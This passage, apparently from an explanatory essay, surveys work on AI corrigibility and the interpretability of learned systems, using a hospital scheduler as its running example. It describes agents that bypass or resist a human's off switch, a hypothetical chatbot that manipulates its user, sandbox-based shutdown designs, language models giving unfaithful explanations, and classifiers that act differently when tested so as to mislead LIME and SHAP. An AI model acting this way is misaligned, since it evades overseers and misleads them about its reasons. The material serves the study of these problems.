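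The three conditions also permit some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would still want it to continue, so all three conditions would hold. Soares and colleagues' definition forbids such manipulation.

Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that is certain to produce an instructable agent if one is possible. It maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions. But testing for vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true values, and developers who knew those could build an agent to maximise them directly. Carey and Everitt concede this problem. The reason for wanting corrigible agents was to be safe against mistakes about human values.

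### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about human values could give an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this idea, in which a robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

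Suppose the theatre scheduler is considering moving an operation to make room for an emergency. The move is worth +10 to the hospital if the ward can cope and −8 if it can't, and the scheduler considers the two equally likely. Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the scheduler asks a manager who always judges correctly, she approves the move if the ward can cope and blocks it if it can't, so asking is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, more than either alternative.

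Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human is perfectly rational, the advantage of asking over the next-best option is the smaller of the average gain she would let through and the average loss she would block. Here these are 5 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

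The agent defers because her answer tells it something about what it is trying to achieve. If she decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 0.5 and the agent should act without her. A real manager is somewhere between the two. If she errs with probability *p*, asking is worth

½ × 10(1 − *p*) − ½ × 8*p* = 5 − 9*p*

and this beats acting only if *p* is below 4/9. That is generous, but only because the agent is so unsure. The same calculation gives much less room to a confident agent:

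| The agent's estimate that the move is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% of the time |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% of the time |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% of the time |

An agent that is completely certain will ask only a judge who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as reasonable in some cases, such as a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. However, the calculation uses the agent's confidence whether or not it is justified. An agent that is 99% sure has the same reason to bypass the manager even when it is wrong, which is when the hospital most needs the switch.

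Human errors are less alarming in the paper's main model than under a fixed *p*, because the human errs less often when more is at stake. Making the agent very uncertain isn't a solution either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent that is too uncertain asks about everything and is too inefficient to be useful.

### When deferring stops paying

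Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, disputes the assumption that the agent will want to learn what the human thinks. Free information is always worth having for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. But designers may prefer agents that give extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes do better, by their own standards, if they avoid evidence that might mislead them. In general, the updating rule also takes too much computation to follow exactly, so a sophisticated agent should expect to break it occasionally. Neth argues that any such expectation makes it rational for the agent to refuse information in some situations.

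His other objection is that a person can be perfectly rational and still lose her say because of a poor connection. Suppose an assistant called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks it could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. The advantage of asking is small because Rob is already 90% sure she will like the hotel. If the line is bad and he mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, in more than about 1.2% of her answers, he does better to book without asking.

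Asking may also have a downside. At the 99% estimate in the table above, consulting even a perfect judge gains only 0.08, so a short delay in theatre could outweigh that gain.

In the original game the human also knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. Their example concerns a user who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. If they run the code, the results are worth:

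| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the −5 outweighs the +3, and agree on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to ask only about the newer code and run the older code without asking, because the older code at worst fails harmlessly. This raises the average payoff to 7/4. The best plan therefore includes running some code without asking the user, even though the assistant shares her goals completely and she is perfectly rational.

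Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more or the agent less can make the agent defer less, although one might hope that either change would restore deference. The answer is simple only at the extremes. The agent can always defer without making the outcome worse if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows.

A user who understood the file game would choose the plan herself, much as a shepherd leaves the details to the dog, so she loses nothing if the assistant bypasses her there. But she would agree to the plan only if she knew that the assistant shared her goals. In practice, people want an off switch largely because they can't be sure of that.

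*The Veto Variable* (2026) questions whether agents will have the right kind of uncertainty. It conjectures that training normally produces agents that treat their goal as settled, so an override only hinders them. It also describes a rival view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable. The off-switch game can't show which view is right, because it takes the agent's uncertainty as given.

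### Agents built to accept shutdown

Recent designs try to secure deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) scores an agent on five weighted terms. From most to least weight, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The waiting term is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits, and −1 if it acts unasked or switches itself off. Because the task reward is bounded, a designer can give the waiting term enough weight that no task reward makes up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits, tells the truth, and leaves the off switch as it was.

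This result follows almost directly from its premise, since the agent waits only because waiting gives it the highest reward. The remaining difficulty is measuring the five things. Nayebi shows that if the agent learns them with small errors, the chance of failure in a single decision grows only in proportion to those errors.

His extension to many decisions needs much stronger conditions. The safety margins, meaning the amounts by which safe behaviour outscores unsafe behaviour, must exceed anything the agent might gain later. Let γ be the weight that the agent gives each round relative to the one before, and α₄ the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. The smallest margin is at most α₄, while the formula for later gains comes to more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). The margins can therefore exceed the later gains only if γ is below 1/9, which is too low for an agent that has to plan a day of surgery.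 At γ = 0.1, the theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows about tenfold with each extra round.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as something the human signals to the robot along with her preferences. "Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so no amount of operating-theatre time saved could justify evading a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that a design of this kind works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state. For example, if a hospital scheduler stops instantly halfway through the morning, someone still has to find beds for the patients in theatre.

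Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but not between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent has nothing to gain from delaying its shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds where agents collect coins and can press a button to keep the game going. Thorstad reports that their agents chose between game lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

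Thorstad objects that an agent trained to be indifferent to how long it runs will pass up large gains. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and only the longer game gives it time to collect both coins. The trained agent still chooses the short game about half the time, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand coins. This is a real drawback wherever running longer is part of doing the job well. A scheduler indifferent to how long it runs wouldn't resist the manager's stop command, but it also would have no reason to warn her that its server was about to fail.

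Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. Developers keep it in an inner sandbox, with the shutdown button just outside. Any system capable of breaking out would press the button, which would shut it down and warn the developers before they had built anything able to escape the outer sandbox. Conitzer's informal theorem assumes that the inner sandbox is easier to escape than the outer one for every dangerous kind of ability, that abilities do not jump past the warning level, that the system really pursues shutdown, and that people stop building stronger systems when the warning comes. *The Law of Stop* observes that no engineer can guarantee this last condition.

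*The Law of Stop* argues that because nobody can guarantee that a mechanism inside the agent will stop it, regulators should rely on permissions and external barriers that don't need the agent's cooperation. The hospital can do some of this today, for example by giving the scheduler a database account that expires at midnight whether or not the scheduler cooperates.

### Responsibility, command and oversight

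In the accounts so far, control means being able to correct or stop the agent. Other accounts concern who is responsible for what the agent does, or what happens between an order and the agent's action.

The idea of "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person may be responsible for a machine without operating it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises the two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it in 2018. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to people's reasons and intentions. *Tracing* requires that at least one person can exert control over the system and bears moral responsibility for what it does. Researchers studying automated driving later separated proximal reasons, such as a driver's wish to turn, from distal ones,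 such as society's values. In the hospital, an agent can respond to the surgeon's request for a longer slot, which is a proximal reason, and ignore the board's policy on fair waiting times, which is a distal one.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by how a system treats an order, and argues that none of them makes a superintelligent system both safe and controllable. The paper's example is a driverless car, but the distinction also applies to the scheduler. Suppose the manager tells the scheduler to stop all work in theatre three. Under *explicit* control, it halts everything at once, even with a patient on the table. Under *implicit* control, it uses common sense and halts after the current operation. Under *aligned* control, it works out that she is worried about an infection and also moves the afternoon's patients to another theatre. Under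 *delegated* control, it closes the theatre without waiting for an order when it judges that this would be best. Results may improve from explicit to delegated control, but the system makes more of the decision.

Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five properties of meaningful control and argues that people could not keep such control over a superintelligence. Under meaningful control, people can understand what the system is doing and why, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. The list is useful for an audit because a system can have some of these properties and lack others. The hospital, for example, might have an excellent stop command for the scheduler but be unable to change its goals without paying for new training.

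Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate control from oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. On their account, control operates before or during the system's use and aims to prevent failures, for example by enforcing a limit in software or having someone approve each action. Oversight either belongs to management and governance or comes after the event, through audits, appeals and reviews. It can prevent harm only by triggering control. For example, if the quarterly review shows that hip patients are losing out, someone must still be able to change the scheduler.

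Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in time, and oversight needs enough understanding to recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood also warn that putting a human in the loop can achieve neither if her approval is a formality and nobody designed the system to act on her judgment. A manager who has to approve forty rebookings a minute is in that position. Whether something counts as oversight or control also depends partly on where managers draw the system's boundary. An inspector who rejects faulty products oversees the machine that makes them, but she is part of the control of the factory as a whole.

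These accounts lead to different conclusions about the same events. For example, in the case where every override works but hip patients' waits drift unnoticed until the quarterly figures come out, the supplier, the board and the manager may each have thought that one of the others was watching for this.

| Account | Was the scheduler under control? |
|---|---|
| Carey and Everitt | Possibly. It obeyed, and if it did enough good overall, nobody ought to have shut it down. |
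| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No. It didn't respond to the board's reasons for fair waits, and nobody was in a position to answer for them. |
| Yampolskiy | Explicitly for single bookings. For the waits, control had in effect passed to the scheduler without anyone deciding to delegate it. |
| Aguirre | Partly. Overrides worked, but people didn't understand what the scheduler was doing. |
| Manheim and Homewood | There was control over single bookings, and oversight that found the drift months late. |

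The board should care most about the second verdict, because a better stop command would not have helped the hip patients. If the scheduler had ignored overrides, the first verdict would have mattered more.

### Doing what people want without obeying them

Suppose a scheduler does exactly what a hospital's staff want every night, but would not follow a different order if they gave one. Do the staff control it?

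If control means reliably achieving one's goals, the staff arguably have it, because they achieve theirs. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the human, given what she can observe, whether or not she asks. They prove that an aligned agent that is also cautious is beneficial, the same guarantee they prove for an instructable one. Alignment needs less supervision and protects people from their own mistaken orders. For example, a car that ignores a toddler's orders on the way to school can still be under the parent's control. Obedience doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on balance and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible.

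The first objection is that people can change their minds. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that works out whether its user would be better off if it shut down. It manipulates her into asking for the wrong thing, then does the opposite, so she always gets the right result. If she came to value being obeyed for its own sake and the chatbot carried on as before, she would be worse off than if it had shut down. Carey and Everitt call an agent *non-obstructive* if it would still do at least as well as shutting down after the human's values and behaviour changed. Alignment doesn't guarantee that an agent is non-obstructive. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human's vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

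The answers agree when the agent isn't sure what people want. Carey and Everitt prove that if a cautious, aligned agent in that position can bring about its own shutdown and doesn't shut down every time, it must keep the human vigilant and obey the shutdown requests she actually makes. An agent that already knew when to stop could ignore her, but this one has no other way to find out.

For an agent that does know, the answer depends on whether its behaviour keeps following people's wishes as they change. If it does, people can direct it by changing what they want, even though they can't command it, and that could count as control under Chin and colleagues' definition. If training instead fixed its goals when they happened to match the staff's, the staff get what they want without controlling it, just as people who want the sun to rise don't control the sunrise. The hospital couldn't tell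 these two agents apart on a night when everyone is happy with the list. It would have to ask for something the scheduler would not have chosen and see what it did.

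## What counts as an explanation of a learned system

The staff can test whether the scheduler follows their wishes by giving it an order it would not have chosen. The test doesn't show why the scheduler moved the hip patient, and people disagree about what kind of answer would explain that. The engineers can produce a complete answer that nobody can use. If the scheduler contains a language model, it can produce an answer that everybody understands but that may be untrue.

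### Opacity and its causes

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined the underlying problem in 2009 while writing about computer simulations. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the steps and facts that bear on whether its results are right. The scheduler may therefore be more opaque to the theatre manager on Tuesday than on Friday, after she has spoken to the engineers.

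Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all those elements. Large neural networks seem to meet this condition. If a model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, a person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need more than 3,000 years to produce one by hand.

But that calculation shows essential opacity only if every multiplication is relevant. If the manager wants to know whether a higher forecast of free beds would have saved the hip patient's slot, almost none of the multiplications are relevant. Someone who calls a system essentially opaque therefore has to say which elements are relevant.

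In a 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people may lack the relevant knowledge. The supplier may keep the scheduler's parameters and training data secret. The manager may have access to them but lack the skill to read them. Or skilled engineers may have full access and still be unable to follow the calculation because it is too large and too unlike human reasoning. A contract or a court can end secrecy, and training or an expert adviser can make up for a lack of skill. Overcoming complexity takes research or a simpler model, and complexity is the only cause that could make a system essentially opaque. If a supplier blames complexity when it is actually protecting a trade secret, it misleads people into thinking the obstacle is permanent.

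### Complete but useless, clear but false

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system does, or how it does it. It is comprehensible if the person it is meant for can understand and use it. A printout of a hospital scheduler's parameters is faithful, but a manager can do nothing with it. The manager could easily understand "We moved the operation because the surgeon was double-booked", but the double-booking may have had nothing to do with the change.

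Language models are prone to the second kind of failure because their training rewards plausible text. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question and told the models to reason step by step. The models chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and wrote fluent arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

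An unfaithful explanation is harder to notice than an unintelligible one. The manager can tell at once that she doesn't understand a printout, but she can't learn whether a clear explanation is true just by reading it. Its truth depends on the system, so somebody has to test it against the system.

### Decisions, behaviour and mechanism

Explaining one decision is easier than explaining all of a system's behaviour, and an explanation that works for one decision may not work for the whole system. In the toy risk score from earlier, a repeat operation adds points only when the surgeon is new to the procedure. "Her risk was high because this was a repeat operation" is therefore a fair explanation of the score for a patient whose surgeon is new, but it doesn't hold for all patients.

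An explanation can also describe only how outputs depend on inputs, or it can describe the mechanism that leads from one to the other. Engineers can find out which inputs matter by changing them and watching the bookings. They then know what the bookings depend on, but not how the network computes them.

| | Inputs and outputs | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | With one more free bed in the forecast, the hip patient would have kept her slot | A unit that detects a repeat operation by a new surgeon pushed her risk score over the limit |
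| All behaviour | When beds run short, hip patients move first | The network estimates each patient's stay in hospital, ranks patients by it and moves the longest stays |

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some people meant that a person could work through the whole model in a reasonable time, some that each part had an intuitive meaning, and some that the training procedure was well understood. Others meant that a model came with explanations after the fact, such as a written reason or a similar past case, which need not describe how it worked. Lipton also pointed out that a simple model can be harder to understand than a neural network if its inputs are heavily processed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that developed after his paper,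 try to find meaningful parts in networks that nobody designed to have them.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a mechanistic explanation must meet four criteria. It must be *model-level*, meaning that it explains the neural network and not the software around it. It must be *ontic*, meaning that it refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this test because there is no aether. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it gives an unbroken chain of steps. For example, it would explain why a heated metal rod expands by saying that the rod's atoms vibrate more and move further apart, not by citing the law that all metals expand when heated. It must also be *falsifiable*, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong.

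The first mark excludes a lot of what people want to know about agents. If the hip patient was moved because of an error in the bed database, even a perfect account of the network would leave out the cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that explaining a model may not be enough to explain a system that uses tools, calls the model repeatedly or has several interacting agents.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's internal activity, layer by layer, on a given range of inputs. A table listing every booking the scheduler would make could be behaviourally faithful, but it would have no intermediate steps to compare with the model's internal activity.

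Explanatory faithfulness makes sense only if the network contains something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the *ur-explanation*, the ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Philosophers of science have long argued that it would be a miracle if theories predicted new facts so well without being roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this argument to support the existence of the ur-explanation, reasoning that a network that does well on new data must also have internal structure that corresponds to structure in the world. They allow that some networks have only memorised answers or learned faulty shortcuts.

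Even a definite ur-explanation may be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a machine uses but nobody could translate into human terms. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that such concepts matter little. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it.

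They offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave the class of intelligences undefined. The strong form would mean that no system in the class is essentially opaque to people in the respects that matter for its behaviour. But it assumes that people have enough time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought, so it could be true and still not help a night manager who has to decide in a minute. How much of today's models anyone has explained is a separate question.

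### How an intervention tests a claimed mechanism

Watching a network is a poor way to find out how it works. Suppose the engineers study *h*, the intermediate unit in the toy risk score, but only in cases where the surgeon is new. In those cases *h* is 1 for repeat operations and 0 for others, so they might conclude that *h* records whether an operation is a repeat. A rival claim is that *h* records whether the operation is a repeat *and* the surgeon is new. They can decide between the claims by moving a value from one case into another:

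1. Run the network on a repeat operation with an experienced surgeon. Here *h* is 0 and the score is 0.
2. Run it on a repeat operation with a new surgeon. Here *h* is 1 and the score is 3.
3. Work out what each claim predicts if the first case is given the value of *h* from the second. If *h* records only whether the operation is a repeat, nothing should change, because both cases are repeats. If it records both facts together, the score should rise to 3.
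4. Run the first case again, overwrite *h* with 1 and let the rest of the network finish.

The score comes out at 3, so the first claim is false and the second has passed a test. Researchers repeat this procedure, called an interchange intervention, over many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the prediction. That rate is the interchange intervention accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set similar conditions for saying that activity inside a network represents something. Observation can establish the first, that the activity carries information about the thing. It can't establish the second, that the network uses that information, or the third, that transplanting the activity can make the network mistake one case for another.

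The replacement value matters a great deal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) begins with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" when the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. The probability of "Scar" was 24% without that group and 91% without 18 random neurons from the same layers.

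Yavuz ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so they could not have encoded which city was the capital. Setting them to zero had removed a steady signal that the model needs for all these questions, rather than facts about particular capitals.

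### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Passing an intervention test is less reassuring because more than one explanation can pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Even this simple task has more than one algorithm. A program can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and accept either case.

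They first tested every possible circuit in the network, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's steps in every interchange test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. More than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network passed these tests, and most were incompatible with one another.

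When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had exactly one explanation. But the number fell when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, at least for up to four gates. Large language models do many tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than a network that does only one.

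Two later studies still found rival explanations in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a standard task. The model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. They found two sets of connections, one of 1,158 and one of 1,289, each under 4% of the total. With every other connection set to zero, either set always ranked the right name above the wrong one. The two sets shared only 96 connections.

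Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. Their search rewarded sets of connections for not overlapping, which is a fair way to show that alternatives exist but gives little evidence about which one the model relies on. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, the network got only 46% right, even though it still had more than nine-tenths of the second set's connections. Either the few connections the two sets share matter a lot or the rest of the network interferes. In both cases, a set of connections that can do a task in isolation may not be doing it in the whole model.

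Yavuz examined the groups of neurons that such demonstrations report, using three small models that answered two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle. He copied the values of 12 neurons from a model's run on an easier question, such as who the film's main character is, into its run on the two-step question. This changed the right answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In the *Lion King* case, four neurons were enough in one model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. That was much more common when the model was initially unsure, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

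*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers a partial answer. It extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open language models made for research, as they copied sequences of common or rare words. The circuits differed in structure, but a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. Internal states from copying words in one frequency range also worked for words in another. This evidence suggests that the searches were sampling from a set of equally good circuits for the same computation. That would explain why two searches disagree about where a computation happens, but not why explanations of the XOR network also disagreed about what the computation was.

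Similar diagrams can mislead too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task. The shared components may be ones the model needs for every task.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether any of this is a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities and make identical predictions. Likewise, if two explanations agree that one more free bed would have saved the hip patient's slot, the manager can use either to answer a complaint. The choice matters more to the engineers, who may use an explanation to change the system. Suppose the scheduler contains two copies of *h*, each adding 1.5 to the risk score when *h* is 1, and flags any score above 1. Either copy is enough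 to raise the flag, so two explanations could each identify a different copy as the mechanism. If the engineers relied on one explanation and deleted only that copy to remove an unfair rule, the other copy would still apply the rule.

### When the translation does the work

So far, each step of an algorithm has matched a particular group of neurons. But real networks often spread one piece of information across many neurons and use each neuron for several pieces. Researchers therefore convert all the activity in a layer into a new list of numbers, assign some of those numbers to each step of the algorithm, swap them between cases, and convert the result back into neuron activity. They usually allow only linear conversions, which in effect rotate the axes used to measure the activity.

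*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task. The proof rests on some fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each input must produce a distinct pattern of activity in every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

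The result follows from these assumptions. If every input puts the layer in a different state, that state identifies the input, so a complicated enough translation can read any fact about the input from it. If the layer can produce every output, the translation back can send each swapped case to a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The translation can therefore be chosen to make the algorithm fit, just as a cipher can be chosen to turn a page of random letters into a poem.

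The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on naming the right person. Their algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the two names appear. With flexible translations, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size when their parameters were still random. With linear translations, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model learned the task.

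A high score in an interchange test therefore reflects the network and the translation together, and a powerful translation can supply the algorithm by itself. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on names that were not in its training data, the translated network no longer matched the algorithm. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a practical safeguard, though a translation that passes could still be supplying some of the algorithm.

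The other defence is to allow only linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence of non-linear encoding in neural networks, but some of the clearest cases are small networks trained on artificial tasks, so the two claims are compatible. However, if the restriction is sound only because of how current language models encode variables, it could fail for later ones.

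### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A simple way to check any explanation method is to apply it to an untrained network with random weights. If the method explains that network as convincingly as a trained one, its explanations can't depend much on what the trained network learned.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this check in 2018 to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its output. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time. Some methods then produced very different maps, as they should. Others, including guided backpropagation, still produced much the same maps. These methods were largely tracing edges in the image, and their maps looked convincing because people also look at edges.

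Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. They represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry has one clear meaning. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that automatic interpretability scores for the entries were similar for trained language models and for models with random parameters. The entries for a random model may reflect real patterns, since text has structure that survives a pass through random layers, but they describe the text more than anything the model learned.

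An owner can also alter a system so that its explanations mislead. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, explain a decision by feeding the system many altered versions of the case and measuring how its output changes. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real people's records but switched to a rule based on a harmless feature when a record looked artificial. Both tools often ranked the harmless feature as the main reason for the decisions, LIME more often than SHAP. Tests that use only inputs and outputs are vulnerable to this whenever a system can distinguish test inputs from real ones.

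### Choosing between explanations

Researchers need a way to choose between explanations that pass the same tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, though each seemed valid. The paper collects criteria from the philosophy of science, which it calls explanatory virtues. It requires an explanation to be falsifiable and to give a causal chain. Of the other virtues, it gives the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data unavailable when the explanation was made) and being hard to vary.

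A hard-to-vary explanation is one that nobody can improve by patching it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score,

*hv*(*E*) = log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where the first term measures how probable explanation *E* makes the observed data and *k* measures how complex *E* is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Suppose the engineers' explanation is that hip patients move first when beds run short, and they add "except on Tuesdays" to cover some odd bookings. If they measure both terms in bits and the exception costs ten bits, it must make the observed bookings at least 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more probable to be worth adding. If it makes them only eight times more probable, it gains three bits and loses ten.

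That calculation needs an agreed measure of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge the field lacks. They also find that circuit explanations do badly on unification, because researchers tend to explain one behaviour at a time and seldom relate the results. They are more hopeful about *compact proofs*, which use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher bound, which tends to expose vague or false explanations. Nobody yet knows how to get informative compact proofs for much larger models.

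Such criteria probably wouldn't narrow the choice to one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't do so for their networks, and they ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation is unique. They also argue that an explanation which predicts a network's activity at every layer probably comes close to it, because such success would otherwise be a miracle. The XOR network weakens this argument, since thousands of incompatible explanations succeeded there. However, their standard is stricter than the tests in that experiment. Many of the circuits left out part of the network, so they could not have predicted its activity at every layer. Requiring an explanation to account for everything inside the network may produce a unique one, but it would be much closer to the parameter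 printout that the manager couldn't use.

### What the law and the standards ask for

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare but does not name surgical scheduling, so the hip patient might first have to argue that the scheduler is covered.

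ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors that influence its results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system did the best thing.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | The person affected by the decision | People in general |
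| About what? | The system's role and the main elements of one decision | The important factors behind the system's results |
| How well? | Clearly and meaningfully | Understandably |
| When? | On request, with no deadline in the article | Not specified |

Neither text requires an explanation to describe a mechanism. The ISO/IEC wording comes closer to requiring faithfulness, because a factor that had no influence on the result can't be an important one. The Act is stricter about who must give the explanation. It puts the duty on the hospital, which may have to investigate if the scheduler cannot produce one.

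A letter would probably satisfy both texts if it told the patient that the scheduler proposed the change, that a shortage of beds was the main reason, and that the night manager approved it. The letter could be true, or the language model in the scheduler could have made up the shortage. Neither text sets a test to distinguish these cases, but the hospital could raise the forecast of free beds and check whether the scheduler still moves the patient.

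## Whether control requires explanation

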